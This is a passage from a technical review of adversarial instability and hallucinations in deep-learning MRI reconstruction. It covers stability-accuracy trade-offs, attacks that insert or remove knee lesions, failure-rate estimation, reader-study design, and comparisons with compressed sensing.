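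$$\|f(y) - x\| \le \eta, \qquad \|f(y') - x'\| \le \eta$$

One way to get from x to x′ is to go from x to its reconstruction, from there to the reconstruction of x′, and finally to x′. The direct distance can't be longer than this route, which is the triangle inequality:

$$\|x - x'\| \le \|x - f(y)\| + \|f(y) - f(y')\| + \|f(y') - x'\|$$

The first and last terms on the right are each at most η. Moving them to the other side gives a minimum distance between the two reconstructions, and dividing by the distance between the measurements gives the amplification:

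$$\frac{\|f(y) - f(y')\|}{\|y - y'\|} \;\ge\; \frac{\|x - x'\| - 2\eta}{\|y - y'\|}$$

For example, take two images that differ by 1, whose measurements differ by only 0.01. If the method recovers both to within 0.05, its outputs must differ by at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.9. A change of 0.01 in the data has then caused a change of at least 0.9 in the image, so the method amplifies that change at least 90 times. (The published theorem uses a single number as the limit for both the recovery error and the distance between the measurements. With that number set to 0.05, it guarantees an amplification of only 18.)

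A method can avoid such a high amplification only by being less accurate on at least one of the two images. Keeping the same pair and varying the permitted error gives this trade-off:

| Largest error on either image | Minimum amplification |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90 |
| 0.25 | 50 |
| 0.45 | 10 |
| 0.495 | 1 |

If the difference between the images lies exactly in the kernel, their measurements are identical and the trade-off disappears. Every deterministic method then returns the same image for both, so its error on at least one of them must be 0.5 or more. Stability is difficult when the measurements differ very slightly. Multi-coil scans have many such cases, and Gottschling and colleagues say their results also cover such ill-conditioned forward operators.

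The inequality depends on the method recovering both images. With one coil and R = 4, it is easy to find a pattern that changes the image a lot but barely changes the data. However, adding such a pattern to a knee scan usually produces an image that looks nothing like a knee. A network isn't expected to recover that image, and if it doesn't, the inequality puts no lower limit on its amplification. The problem arises when both images are realistic, for example when they differ by a thin tear whose frequencies lie mostly on skipped lines. Compressed sensing avoids this problem for images that are sparse enough, provided the sampling pattern keeps the measurements of all such images well apart.

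This may explain why Deep MRI and AUTOMAP preserved small details so well but were so sensitive to perturbations. If a detail barely changes the data, a method that recovers it must respond strongly to that small change, which an attacker can imitate or cancel. But Antun and colleagues didn't measure how much the details they added changed the data, and a network may also be unstable where the data determine the image well. The inequality therefore gives one sufficient cause of instability but doesn't show that it caused every observed failure.

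However, it limits what a defence can achieve. A network combined with a filter or correction step still turns measurements into an image, so the same inequality applies to the combination. If the original network recovers two realistic images from nearly identical data, no defence can remove the amplification between them and keep both reconstructions accurate. A defence can remove instability without reducing accuracy only where the network is more sensitive than accurate reconstruction requires.

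### What the no-free-lunch theorems add

Gottschling and colleagues call several of their results "no free lunch" theorems because each identifies a drawback of unusually good performance. One theorem shows that if a method performs well on a single image by recovering a detail that the measurements barely record, it can wrongly transfer that detail to another image.

A stable method can still hallucinate. Let x′ be an image of a healthy knee and x the same image with a small lesion, again with a difference of 1 between the images and 0.01 between their measurements. Suppose the method reconstructs x to within 0.05 and amplifies any change in the measurements by at most a factor of 10. Replacing the lesion data with the healthy data then changes the output by at most 0.1, so the reconstruction of the healthy knee is within 0.15 of the lesion image and at least 0.85 from the correct one. This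 hallucination occurs without any perturbation, and a stability test alone would not detect it.

A method that recovers two or more images too well can either hallucinate or be unstable, as in the 90-fold example. Gottschling and colleagues say such a method overperforms, meaning that it recovers more than the measurements can reliably support, not that its average score is high. A network with an excellent SSIM may overperform on a few pairs of images and perform reasonably on the rest.

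They also argue that ordinary training can encourage these problems. The training loss falls as the output gets closer to the fully sampled reference, and it has no term that penalises recovering details close to the kernel. If two training images have nearly identical measurements, lowering the error on both pushes the network towards a steep change in output between those measurements. Adding more training images doesn't necessarily help, since it may add more such pairs.

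Gottschling and colleagues prove that balancing accuracy against stability is difficult in general, and that for some problems it may be impossible to construct an optimal reconstruction method. Part of the balance depends on the scan and the anatomy rather than on the network. If two realistic images a distance of 1 apart can produce the same measurements, no method can guarantee an error below 0.5. Iagaru and colleagues cite *Average kernel sizes*, a 2025 paper by Gottschling and others on computable accuracy bounds of this kind. With such a bound, a tester could separate unavoidable error from the error that a particular network adds.

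### Stable networks that training may not find

For some reconstruction problems, training can fail to produce an accurate and stable network even though one exists. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) prove in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* that, for some well-conditioned problems, no algorithm can compute such a network from the available data. This holds even for algorithms that make random choices, as most training methods do.

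A small example shows how a problem can have a solution that a computer can't reliably find. A scanner measures y = a + (1 + t)b, where a and b are non-negative and t is a fixed property of the equipment, very close to 0. The task is to find the a and b that fit y with the smallest sum, a simple form of the sparsity rule in compressed sensing. The answer is a = 0 and b = y/(1 + t) if t is slightly positive, and a = y and b = 0 if t is slightly negative. Both rules are stable, because a small change in y causes only a small change in the answer. But choosing the right rule requires knowing the sign of t. A computer that reads t to 20 decimal places and finds only zeros can't determine the sign, and reading 20 more may not help. Whichever rule it chooses, t could still have a value that matches the digits read so far and makes that rule wrong.

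The theorem in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, the preprint of the same paper, grades the difficulty by the number of correct digits. For any whole number K greater than 2 and any number of training samples L, there are problems with all of these properties:

- No algorithm can compute a network accurate to K digits with a probability above one half.
- An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but may need an unlimited amount of training data.
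- An algorithm can reach K − 2 digits with no more than L samples.

With K = 5 and L = 1,000, for instance, three correct digits are achievable from 1,000 examples, four may need arbitrarily many examples, and five are impossible. The theorem proves that such problems exist, but Colbrook and colleagues don't show that knee MRI at R = 4 is one of them. Three correct digits would also be more than enough for most medical images. The theorem does show that even when a stable and accurate network exists in theory, no amount of data and computing power is guaranteed to find it.

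Colbrook and colleagues also give conditions under which an algorithm can succeed. One is sparsity in levels, which *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) mentions. A wavelet transform splits an image into scales from coarse to fine, and an image is sparse in levels if each scale has only a limited number of large coefficients. Natural images usually have a much higher proportion of large coefficients at coarse scales than at fine ones. The sampling pattern has to match this by sampling low frequencies more densely than high ones.

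For images of this kind, Colbrook and colleagues construct fast iterative restarted networks, or FIRENETs. Like MoDL, a FIRENET is an unrolled iterative algorithm, but it keeps the sparsity penalty and takes its weights from the forward operator and the sparsity model. It runs a block of iterations, rescales its settings and starts the next block from the result. Restarting this way shrinks the error by a constant factor per block, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy required. If reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes ten extra layers, reducing it to 0.001 takes about ten more. Colbrook and colleagues prove that the networks are stable and confirm this in numerical tests.

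A FIRENET is close to compressed sensing written as a network, so its guarantee is subject to the limits of the sparsity assumption. The guarantee doesn't show that a network with a learned denoiser could be equally stable without losing some of its advantage in image quality. One FIRENET experiment is more directly relevant to protecting an existing network. A few FIRENET layers were attached to the end of AUTOMAP and received both the measurements and AUTOMAP's output. The combination withstood perturbations that had ruined AUTOMAP's images, without any change to AUTOMAP's weights.

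### How often ordinary noise would cause a failure

In the PNAS version of their study, Antun and colleagues revisited whether failures are rare. They sampled at random around a bad perturbation they had already found, and the severe artefacts persisted. This suggests that the perturbation lies inside a region of bad ones. They concluded that the probability of hitting this region is greater than zero and that failures are not necessarily rare.

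Gottschling and colleagues prove a general version of this for random noise, including Gaussian noise. If a method is continuous, a slight change to a bad perturbation changes the output only slightly, so a small ball of bad perturbations surrounds every bad one. Gaussian noise has some chance of landing in any such ball, so the chance of a failure is above zero.

Gottschling and colleagues describe hallucinations and instabilities, where they occur, as "not rare events". Buğday and colleagues explain this phrase as meaning a non-zero probability, which is much weaker than most readers would assume. Suppose a scan has 10,000 measured values, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The length of the noise vector is nearly always close to √10,000 × σ = 100σ. Suppose also that the noise vectors that cause a failure form a ball of radius 50σ, half the typical length of the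 noise. Wherever the ball lies, the probability that the noise falls inside it is below 10<sup>−1,380</sup>. The theorem holds in this example, even though nobody would ever see a failure.

A bad region with a different shape can give a very different probability of failure. Suppose that the reconstruction fails whenever the noise along one particular direction exceeds 4σ, regardless of the other 9,999 directions. Noise along any single direction has a standard deviation of σ, so the probability of failure is about 1 in 32,000. At a hospital that reconstructs thousands of slices a day, such failures would occur every few weeks or more often. With a threshold of 6σ, the probability falls to about one in a billion. Resampling close to a known bad perturbation can't distinguish these cases, because it starts inside the bad region and doesn't measure how far the region extends or how close it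 comes to ordinary noise.

In the 90-fold example, random noise also changes the output less than an attack of the same size, for the same reason as in the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues. Noise of length 0.01, spread evenly over 10,000 directions, typically has a component of only 0.0001 in the direction from y to y′. Amplified 90-fold, that becomes 0.009 instead of 0.9. Networks can therefore handle noise well on average and still fail badly in the worst case. The paper that introduced AUTOMAP claimed "superior immunity to noise" for learned reconstruction, as quoted by Colbrook in *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*. This may well be true of typical noise, despite AUTOMAP's failures under attack.

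Buğday and colleagues go too far when they conclude from their attack that noise alone can easily cause hallucinations in practice. Their perturbations look like noise, but a 150-step search produced each one. The success of that search does not directly show how often random noise would have the same effect.

A failure rate under realistic disturbances is missing, but a tester could estimate it for a given network. A scanner can record noise alone, without exciting the tissue, to measure how strong the noise is in each coil and how it varies between coils. The tester would draw many random noise samples with these properties, add them to scans with known references, reconstruct the images and count the failures. The definition of failure should include the loss or appearance of a small detail, because an average over the whole image could miss it. Benchmark scans already contain noise, so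 adding more of equal strength raises the noise level by about 40% and probably overstates the failure rate a little.

If N independent trials produce no failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/N. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 reconstructions without a failure, and ruling out a rate above 1 in a million takes about three million. At a tenth of a second each, three million reconstructions would take about three and a half days on one processor. Getting enough variety is harder, because three million noise samples added to scans of only 20 patients would provide little evidence about the failure rate for other patients.

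For failures rarer than that, the tester could measure the distance from the clean data to the nearest bad perturbation, in units of σ. If the edge of the bad region is roughly flat, a distance of 4σ corresponds to the 1 in 32,000 probability above, but a curved edge would change that probability. An attack gives only an upper limit on the distance, since a better search might find a closer bad perturbation.

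Neither estimate covers patient movement or faulty equipment, whose effects may not be spread evenly over thousands of directions. If a slight movement pushes the data in a bad direction, it could do so in every scan where the patient moves that way. The tester would have to simulate each such disturbance separately, with its own range of sizes, or scan the same volunteers repeatedly and look for details that appear in some scans but not others.

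## Whether the altered images would mislead a diagnosis

Some failed reconstructions look so bad that a radiologist would reject them at once. The attacked MoDL images in the test by Jia and colleagues, which had an average SSIM of 0.439, probably belong in this group. The patient then needs another scan, which takes time and money, but is not misdiagnosed. A small false tear in an otherwise clean image is more dangerous, because the radiologist has no obvious reason to doubt it.

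In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration use this difference to define a hallucination as a plausible error. A hallucination is impactful if it makes the device worse at its medical task and benign if it doesn't. Streaks in a CT image can also be harmful, but they don't count as hallucinations because a radiologist recognises them and knows what causes them. In one example, a network that sharpens CT images added two loops of bowel, and the error was evident only when the image was compared with the reference.

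Granstedt and colleagues argue that a network could therefore harm more patients than an older method even if it makes fewer errors. Suppose the older method makes 10 serious errors in 1,000 scans and radiologists notice 9, while the network makes 4 and they notice 1. Radiologists would then miss one error with the older method and three with the network.

A worst-case perturbation can show that a network is unstable without showing that the resulting image is plausible. Most of the attacks described so far maximise the squared error, which doesn't require the image to be believable. A few studies come closer to the clinical question by attacking small features or the parts of the image that matter for a diagnosis.

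### Small features that disappear

Cheng, Calivá and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing The False Negative Problem of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, searched for small features that are visible in the fully sampled image but vanish in the reconstruction. They considered two explanations: undersampling might destroy the information about the feature, or it might only weaken that information, which the network then fails to use because such features were rare in its training data.

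Calivá, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, extended this work. Their search on single-coil fastMRI knee scans has four steps:

1. Draw a random shape of 10 connected pixels at a random place in the central 120 × 120 pixels.
2. Add it to the fully sampled image and simulate an undersampled scan of the result.
3. Reconstruct the image and compute the NMSE in a small area that covers the shape and a 5-pixel margin.
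4. Try 11 shapes on each image and keep the one with the largest error.

Unlike the perturbation in an ordinary adversarial attack, the added feature is meant to be visible, and a correct reconstruction should show it. The search also needs no gradients. Calivá and colleagues counted a feature as lost if its NMSE exceeded 0.25, because features above that level were no longer visible. They tested a U-Net and the invertible recurrent inference machine (I-RIM), which won the single-coil track of the 2019 fastMRI challenge.

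| Network | Images with a lost feature, R = 4 | Images with a lost feature, R = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 88.89% | 92.96% |
| I-RIM | 10.62% | 91.00% |

These figures are easy to misread, because they give the share of images on which the worst of 11 features disappeared. If every feature had an independent 18% chance of being lost, at least one of the 11 would disappear on about 89% of images. The U-Net's result at R = 4 is therefore compatible with losing about one random feature in five. The same calculation gives about one in a hundred for I-RIM at R = 4. (If the chance differs from image to image, the true averages are somewhat higher.)

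Calivá and colleagues checked whether undersampling had destroyed the information by comparing the undersampled images with and without each feature. The two differed by more than a noise threshold in more than 99% of cases. This is a weak test, because a 10-pixel feature spreads its energy over most of k-space and a scan at R = 4 will nearly always record some of it. Retraining the U-Net on such features provides better evidence. It cut the network's failure rate at R = 4 to 3.4%, so most of the lost features must have been recoverable from the data.

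### The link to real knee lesions

Calivá and colleagues also had a radiologist draw boxes around real abnormalities in the knee scans, since a shape of 10 random pixels isn't a lesion. These included damaged cartilage, bone marrow lesions, cysts and tears of the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee. At R = 4, the U-Net's average NMSE was 0.052 inside the boxes and 0.035 for whole images. At R = 8, it was 0.092 inside the boxes and 0.049 for whole images.

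The U-Net therefore reconstructed lesions less accurately than the image as a whole, but far more accurately than the worst synthetic features, whose average NMSE at R = 4 was 0.58. This comparison is rough because the boxes also contain surrounding tissue. Still, Calivá and colleagues accept that their synthetic features may not represent real abnormalities.

They then trained a classifier to decide whether a small patch of a knee image contained an abnormality, and ran it on the reconstructions. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal patches that it flagged, and specificity is the share of normal patches that it cleared. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well it separates the two groups over all possible thresholds, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. These are the results for patches of 64 × 64 pixels:

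| Image | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully sampled | 78.4% | 80.5% | 0.879 |
| U-Net, R = 4 | 69.9% | 83.1% | 0.865 |
| U-Net, R = 8 | 60.1% | 88.6% | 0.861 |
| I-RIM, R = 4 | 81.5% | 76.5% | 0.866 |
| I-RIM, R = 8 | 75.6% | 78.6% | 0.852 |

The classifier found nearly a quarter fewer lesions in the U-Net reconstructions at R = 8 than in the fully sampled images, mainly because it had become less likely to label anything abnormal. Specificity rose as sensitivity fell, and the AUC hardly changed, so a lower threshold would probably recover much of the lost sensitivity. On patches of 32 × 32 pixels, sensitivity was higher for the U-Net at R = 4 than for the fully sampled images. Calivá and colleagues expected some of the drop in sensitivity to come from subtle changes in pixel intensity.

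Most of the evidence that ordinary reconstruction removes real lesions comes from individual cases. Cheng and colleagues show one case in which the U-Net turned a small cartilage lesion in the thigh bone into a poorly defined bright area.

### Attacks aimed at a diagnosed injury

Morshuis and colleagues attacked knee scans with injuries marked in fastMRI+, a public set of pathology annotations. They searched for the k-space noise that most damaged the annotated region. As the noise budget grew, SSIM in these regions fell at a similar rate for the U-Net and E2E-VarNet, although E2E-VarNet always scored higher. They found the similar rate surprising because E2E-VarNet has data-consistency steps, but those steps pull the image towards the measurements, which the attack has altered.

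A senior radiologist helped them interpret several of the images, all at R = 8. The injuries affect the anterior cruciate ligament (ACL), which stabilises the knee:

| Disturbance | Network | True injury | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-space noise, 2% | U-Net | Mild sprain | Acute injury |
| k-space noise, 2% | E2E-VarNet | Mild sprain | Old tear |
| k-space noise | E2E-VarNet | Rupture | Rupture missed |
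| Rotation of −4.9° | U-Net | Mild sprain | Tear |

These misreadings matter more than a fall in SSIM because they could change a patient's treatment. But each row describes one image, and Morshuis and colleagues report what a doctor could conclude from it. They don't report a test in which radiologists diagnosed the images without knowing the answer.

In the rupture example, attacking the whole image changed the ligament much less than attacking the ligament alone. This may explain why an earlier study that attacked whole images found diagnostically relevant regions largely unaffected. A whole-image attack concentrates its limited perturbation wherever it can cause the most error, which may be in an area irrelevant to the diagnosis. Tests of clinical risk should therefore also attack the diagnostically relevant regions.

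The rotations caused less damage than the noise, as expected, since the search could choose only one angle. In the example Morshuis and colleagues examined closely, SSIM dropped substantially over a range of angles, so the patient wouldn't have to lie at exactly the worst one. They rotated the images from all the coils, which simulates a knee and its coil turning together rather than a knee turning inside a fixed coil.

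Morshuis and colleagues used smaller versions of the networks so that they would fit in their processors' memory. Their E2E-VarNet had 8 stages instead of 12, and both networks had half the usual number of channels. They expected the full-size networks to behave similarly but left testing this for later work.

### Inserting a false line

Buğday and colleagues did attack the publicly released versions of both networks, with the more specific aim of inserting a short white line in the centre of the image. With t for the image containing the line and m for a mask that is 1 in the line's region and 0 elsewhere, the attack solves

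$$\min_{\|w\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{\|m \odot (f(y_\Omega + w) - t)\|_2^2}{\|m\|_1} + \frac{\|(1-m) \odot (f(y_\Omega + w) - f(y_\Omega))\|_2^2}{\|1-m\|_1}$$

Here w is the change to k-space and ⊙ multiplies images pixel by pixel. If each term were not divided by its number of pixels, the line would have little effect. For a line covering 100 of 102,400 pixels, the division gives each line pixel about 1,000 times the weight of a background pixel.

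Each of the 150 steps was a tenth of the budget in size. The scores below compare clean with perturbed images, and each cell gives the average for the zero-filled images first and the average for the reconstructions second:

| Network and data | PSNR (dB) | Normalised root mean squared error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, single-coil knee | 55.60 → 34.24 | 0.01 → 0.17 | 1.00 → 0.95 |
| U-Net, multi-coil knee | 50.35 → 28.48 | 0.02 → 0.23 | 1.00 → 0.82 |
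| U-Net, multi-coil brain | 61.72 → 26.00 | 0.01 → 0.76 | 1.00 → 0.68 |
| E2E-VarNet, multi-coil knee | 50.69 → 31.70 | 0.02 → 0.42 | 1.00 → 0.93 |
| E2E-VarNet, multi-coil brain | 60.10 → 41.72 | 0.01 → 0.10 | 1.00 → 0.98 |

For the U-Net on multi-coil knees, the PSNR is almost 22 dB lower for the outputs than for the inputs, so the network has turned a barely visible difference into a large one. But we can't tell from these scores whether the line appeared. Suppose an attack on a 320 × 320 image worked perfectly, adding only a line 50 pixels long and 2 pixels wide, brighter than its surroundings by half the maximum intensity. The reconstructions with and without the attack would then have a PSNR of about 36 dB and an SSIM of at least 0.995, since fewer than one in 200 of the SSIM windows would touch the line. Both scores would be even higher if the attack failed and changed nothing.

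An SSIM of 0.82 or 0.68 must therefore reflect damage well beyond the line. Buğday and colleagues likewise saw changes to the shape of the knee joint and false grooves on the surface of the brain in the example images. Some of the damage is probably too severe to fool anyone. For the U-Net on brain scans, the normalised error averaged 0.76 with a standard deviation of 1.07, so on some scans the error was larger than the image.

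Buğday and colleagues also take the final value of the objective, usually 10<sup>−8</sup> or less, as a sign that the attack succeeded. This isn't convincing, because the pixel values were probably tiny as well. Changes of at most 10<sup>−6</sup> in k-space altered the zero-filled images by 1–2%, which implies typical pixel values of about 10<sup>−4</sup> or less. Squaring 10<sup>−4</sup> gives 10<sup>−8</sup>, so the objective could be this small even if the line never appeared. The error inside the mask, divided by the contrast of the line, would be a better measure of success.

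A white line isn't a pathology either. Buğday and colleagues marked the suspected hallucinations themselves and do not report having a radiologist read the images, so their claim that the images could mislead an expert remains untested. As a more realistic experiment, they suggest copying a real meniscal tear from one patient's scan and using it as the target for a healthy knee.

### Why whole-image scores miss false features

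A hospital has no clean reconstruction to compare a suspect image with. Buğday and colleagues therefore tested whether a defender could detect the attack by comparing the network's image with a total-variation reconstruction of the same data, which they assumed would not contain hallucinations. They computed PSNR, SSIM and normalised error between the two images for both clean and perturbed data. The scores overlapped almost completely, so no threshold could reliably separate clean scans from perturbed ones.

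This is probably because the two methods' images already differ in noise and texture throughout. Total variation scored 30.88 dB against the fully sampled knee images at R = 4, and it should score about the same against a good network's output. Adding the line from the example above would lower that score by only about 1 dB. Real scans differ from one another by much more, because some are noisier or show more fine detail. The attacks on the U-Net often changed the image more than the line would, but evidently not enough to stand out.

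A map of the local differences might reveal more than a single average for each image does, but it would also flag many places where total variation has smoothed away real texture. A check against the measurements could miss a false feature that hardly affects the acquired data.

Whole-image scores such as SSIM can still help choose between reconstruction methods, although they don't show whether a particular image contains a false feature. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) compared SSIM with six radiologists' rankings of how well each image showed the pathology. The finalist with the best SSIM also received the best ranking in 16 of 18 cases.

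Harmless differences can also lower SSIM. One team in the challenge set the air around the head to almost zero, whereas the reference images contained noise there. Muckley and colleagues estimate that this clinically irrelevant choice lowered the team's SSIM by about 0.3.

### Hallucinations without an attacker

Muckley and colleagues found hallucinations in the challenge entries even though nobody had perturbed the data. At R = 4, one finalist's network added a false blood vessel to a brain scan, possibly because surgical staples had distorted the signal. At R = 8, another added a bright line that looked like a gap filled with cerebrospinal fluid. A third network, tested on scans from manufacturers absent from the training data, added what looked like a groove in the brain's surface or a prominent vessel. In some cases a network turned an abnormality into a normal-looking structure. The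 example images had high SSIM scores.

*Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), a review, links hallucinations to wrong assumptions about the image, for instance when a scan differs from the training data. The staples and the unfamiliar scanners fit this explanation. The false grooves also resemble those that Buğday and colleagues produced on purpose. But similar-looking errors can have different causes, and nobody has shown that the challenge examples were caused by the kind of small disturbance an attack imitates. Muckley and colleagues don't give the number of hallucinations per scan, so the missing failure rate can't be calculated from their results.

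Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI*, scanned a 30-year-old man's painful hip twice in one session at a hospital. The conventional scan took 3 minutes and 3 seconds and showed intact cartilage. The accelerated scan took 2 minutes and 3 seconds, and Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial product from Siemens Healthineers, reconstructed it. The reconstructed images showed cartilage peeling away from the bone (delamination) and a second, more diffuse cartilage defect. Both were visible on at least 11 consecutive images, so a radiologist checking neighbouring slices would have appeared to confirm them.

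Granstedt and colleagues cite this case as clinical confirmation of the concern about hallucinations. The case is strong enough to justify further testing, but it involves one patient, and the two scans differed in more than their reconstruction. The accelerated scan's pixels were less than a quarter the area of the conventional scan's, and it averaged fewer repeated measurements. Bosbach and colleagues treated the conventional scan as correct and report no surgical inspection of the joint. Their explanation is the most likely, but the comparison can't completely rule out a real defect that only the sharper scan revealed, or an artefact already present in the raw data.

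### What a reader study would have to measure

Radiologists have often judged learned reconstructions by ranking them. *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (2020) describes the 2019 fastMRI challenge, in which radiologists ranked overall image quality. In the 2020 challenge, they ranked how well the images depicted pathology, with the fully sampled image as a reference. In practice, a radiologist has to make a diagnosis without that reference.

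A reader study of adversarial harm would need four versions of each patient's scan: the fully sampled image, the clean reconstruction, the reconstruction after an attack, and the reconstruction after random noise of the same size. Comparing the first two would show the harm from ordinary reconstruction, and comparing the last two would show how much harm comes from choosing the perturbation deliberately. To judge a defence, the study would add defended reconstructions of both the clean and the attacked data, because a defence that removes false tears might also blur real ones.

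Radiologists would read each version without knowing which one it was, with enough time between readings to forget the patient. They would judge whether each image was good enough for a diagnosis and, if it was, make one. Suppose they reject 60 of 100 attacked scans and misdiagnose 10 of the remaining 40. Those 10 are the dangerous failures, but an average error over all 100 scans would mostly reflect the 60 that nobody would have used.

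Radiologists would make some errors without any attack. If they change their diagnosis on 5% of scans when they read the same image twice, a change on 6% of attacked scans is weak evidence that the attack misled them. The study would also need healthy patients, to count false findings, and patients with small lesions, to count missed lesions.

The readers should see the complete examination. The networks in these tests reconstruct each slice separately, so an attack on one slice may produce a tear that is missing from the neighbouring slices, and a radiologist might therefore dismiss it. An attack that made the tear continue through several slices would be a harder test, and the hip case suggests that false features can extend across slices.

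Finally, the study needs a reliable way to establish the correct diagnosis, such as surgery. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports that a research team compared knee scans made with sixfold acceleration and learned reconstruction with what surgeons found inside the joint. Readers detected all ACL tears, 90% of medial meniscus tears and 76% of lateral meniscus tears. These figures suggest that learned reconstruction can support good diagnoses on ordinary scans, but they don't show whether a conventional scan would have revealed the missed tears. The patients also all had surgery, so they aren't typical of everyone who gets a knee scan.

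Such a study would need many scans and many hours of radiologists' time. Even if none of 300 attacked scans led to a wrong diagnosis that was accepted, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such diagnoses would still be about 1%. If six radiologists each read four versions of every scan, they would do 7,200 readings, which would take 600 hours at five minutes each.

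## Whether classical reconstruction methods are more stable

Classical methods such as parallel imaging and compressed sensing also fail under attacks built for them. Whether they fail more easily than networks is still an open question, because the ranking changes with the size of the perturbation and how damage is measured. If a classical method would have failed where a network did, going back to it doesn't solve the problem, and it can't serve as the standard that a defended network has to match.

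### Why classical methods might be safer

The main argument for compressed sensing is a recovery guarantee. Suppose the noise in the data has a Euclidean norm of at most η. Under suitable conditions, the reconstruction x̂ satisfies

$$\|\hat{x} - x\|_2 \le C\eta$$

for some constant C. This covers every disturbance of that size, including the worst one, which is why Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, chose total variation as their reference method. The image must be sparse enough, which for total variation means that its intensity changes in few places, and the sampling pattern must suit such images. A real knee is only approximately sparse. The guarantee also allows some amplification: if C is 10, a disturbance of 0.01 can cause an error of 0.1.

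Buğday and colleagues argue that classical methods should avoid the networks' instability because they have favourable continuity properties. But continuity alone doesn't limit amplification, since a function that multiplies its input by a million is continuous, and so is an ordinary U-Net. Convex penalties, such as total variation and the sum of absolute wavelet coefficients, give a more useful limit. If the data change by w, the simulated scan of the reconstruction changes by no more than the size of w:

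$$\|E_\Omega\hat{x}(y_\Omega + w) - E_\Omega\hat{x}(y_\Omega)\|_2 \le \|w\|_2$$

A U-Net without data consistency has no such limit. However, the image itself can still change a lot in directions the scan barely records.

With the simpler penalty λ‖x‖², known as Tikhonov regularisation, a tester can calculate the worst case exactly. If the scan records a direction at strength s, the method multiplies a data error in that direction by s/(s² + λ), which is at most 1/(2√λ). This limit is 5 for λ = 0.01 and 50 for λ = 0.0001. But the larger λ also shrinks true detail more. A detail recorded at s = 0.1 keeps half its size at λ = 0.01 and 99% at λ = 0.0001. Stability therefore depends on the choice of λ as well as the method. *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (2024) illustrates this with a toy problem in which a weakly regularised reconstruction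 was very susceptible to PGD.

Errors from classical methods may also be easier to recognise. Granstedt and colleagues argue that conventional regularisers behave predictably, so a radiologist who thinks smoothing has blurred a lesion can turn the smoothing off.

The most influential experimental evidence comes from Antun and colleagues, who built perturbations for networks, gave the same perturbed data to compressed-sensing methods and saw little change in the reconstructions.

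### Why the transfer test is unfair

That test compares a white-box attack on the network with a transfer attack on the classical method. Suppose two methods each amplify errors 50-fold in one direction and leave errors in every perpendicular direction the same size, and the direction each method amplifies is perpendicular to the other's. An attack built for the first method does 50 times as much damage to it as to the second, although the two are equally unstable.

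In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) built perturbations for a U-Net and for wavelet-based compressed sensing, then tested each set on the other method. The perturbations built for the U-Net had a fairly mild effect on compressed sensing. Those built for compressed sensing substantially damaged its reconstructions but had only a mild effect on the U-Net. Someone who ran only the second comparison would have concluded that the network was the stable method.

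Attacking a classical method is harder because its output is the solution of an optimisation problem, whose gradient is not directly available. Estimating the gradient by changing one measurement at a time is too slow, because 15 coils at R = 4 on a 320 × 320 grid give 768,000 real and imaginary values to change, and each change needs its own reconstruction. Genzel and colleagues instead unrolled the total-variation algorithm into a fixed number of steps and backpropagated through them.

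Darestani and colleagues avoided unrolling by searching for the image and the perturbation together:

$$\min_{x,\;\|w\|_2 \le \epsilon} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|E_\Omega x - (y_\Omega + w)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|Hx\|_1 - \beta\|x - x^*\|_2^2$$

Here H is the wavelet transform and x* is the true image. The first two terms are the ordinary compressed-sensing objective, and the last rewards images far from x*. The attack therefore searches for altered data that a wrong image would fit well. Darestani and colleagues then discarded the wrong image and ran the normal reconstruction on the altered data to measure the actual damage.

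### Attacks built for each method

Darestani and colleagues attacked E2E-VarNet, a U-Net, wavelet-based compressed sensing and ConvDecoder, an untrained network fit to each scan separately. They used ten multi-coil fastMRI knee images at R = 4 and perturbations of up to 8% of the k-space norm. Every method was vulnerable to perturbations designed for it. Replacing wavelets with either of two other sparsity transforms made little difference.

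In Darestani and colleagues' curves, ConvDecoder looked slightly more robust than the U-Net and compressed sensing, and E2E-VarNet looked slightly less robust than those two. They warn against treating this as a ranking, because the search may have found the worst perturbation for one method but not for another. The attacks on trained networks also maximised the distance from the clean reconstruction, while the attack on compressed sensing used the distance from the true image.

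Genzel and colleagues reached a conclusion more favourable to networks. They simulated single-coil scans from fastMRI knee images, sampling about 17% of k-space along 50 radial lines. They attacked each method with PGD from several random starts and measured the distance from the true image. ItNet is an unrolled network with data-consistency steps, and Tira is a network that, like the U-Net, cleans up the zero-filled image. These are the average errors as a percentage of the image's norm:

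| Method | No added noise | 1% adversarial noise | 2.5% adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 8.39% | 10.34% | 12.96% |
| U-Net | 8.18% | 8.67% | 9.84% |
| Tira | 7.97% | 8.58% | 10.16% |
| ItNet | 7.08% | 7.67% | 9.20% |

Total variation's error rose by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for the U-Net and 2.1 for ItNet. ItNet was still more accurate under a 1% attack than total variation was under no attack.

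The networks' advantage over total variation was smaller on artificial images made of ellipses, which suit total variation well. Without noise, total variation had an error of only 0.44%, against 1.45% for ItNet. With 8% adversarial noise, the errors were 20.7% for total variation and 19.0% for ItNet. With 8% random noise, they were 5.5% and 2.5%, so adversarial noise does more harm than random noise to classical methods too.

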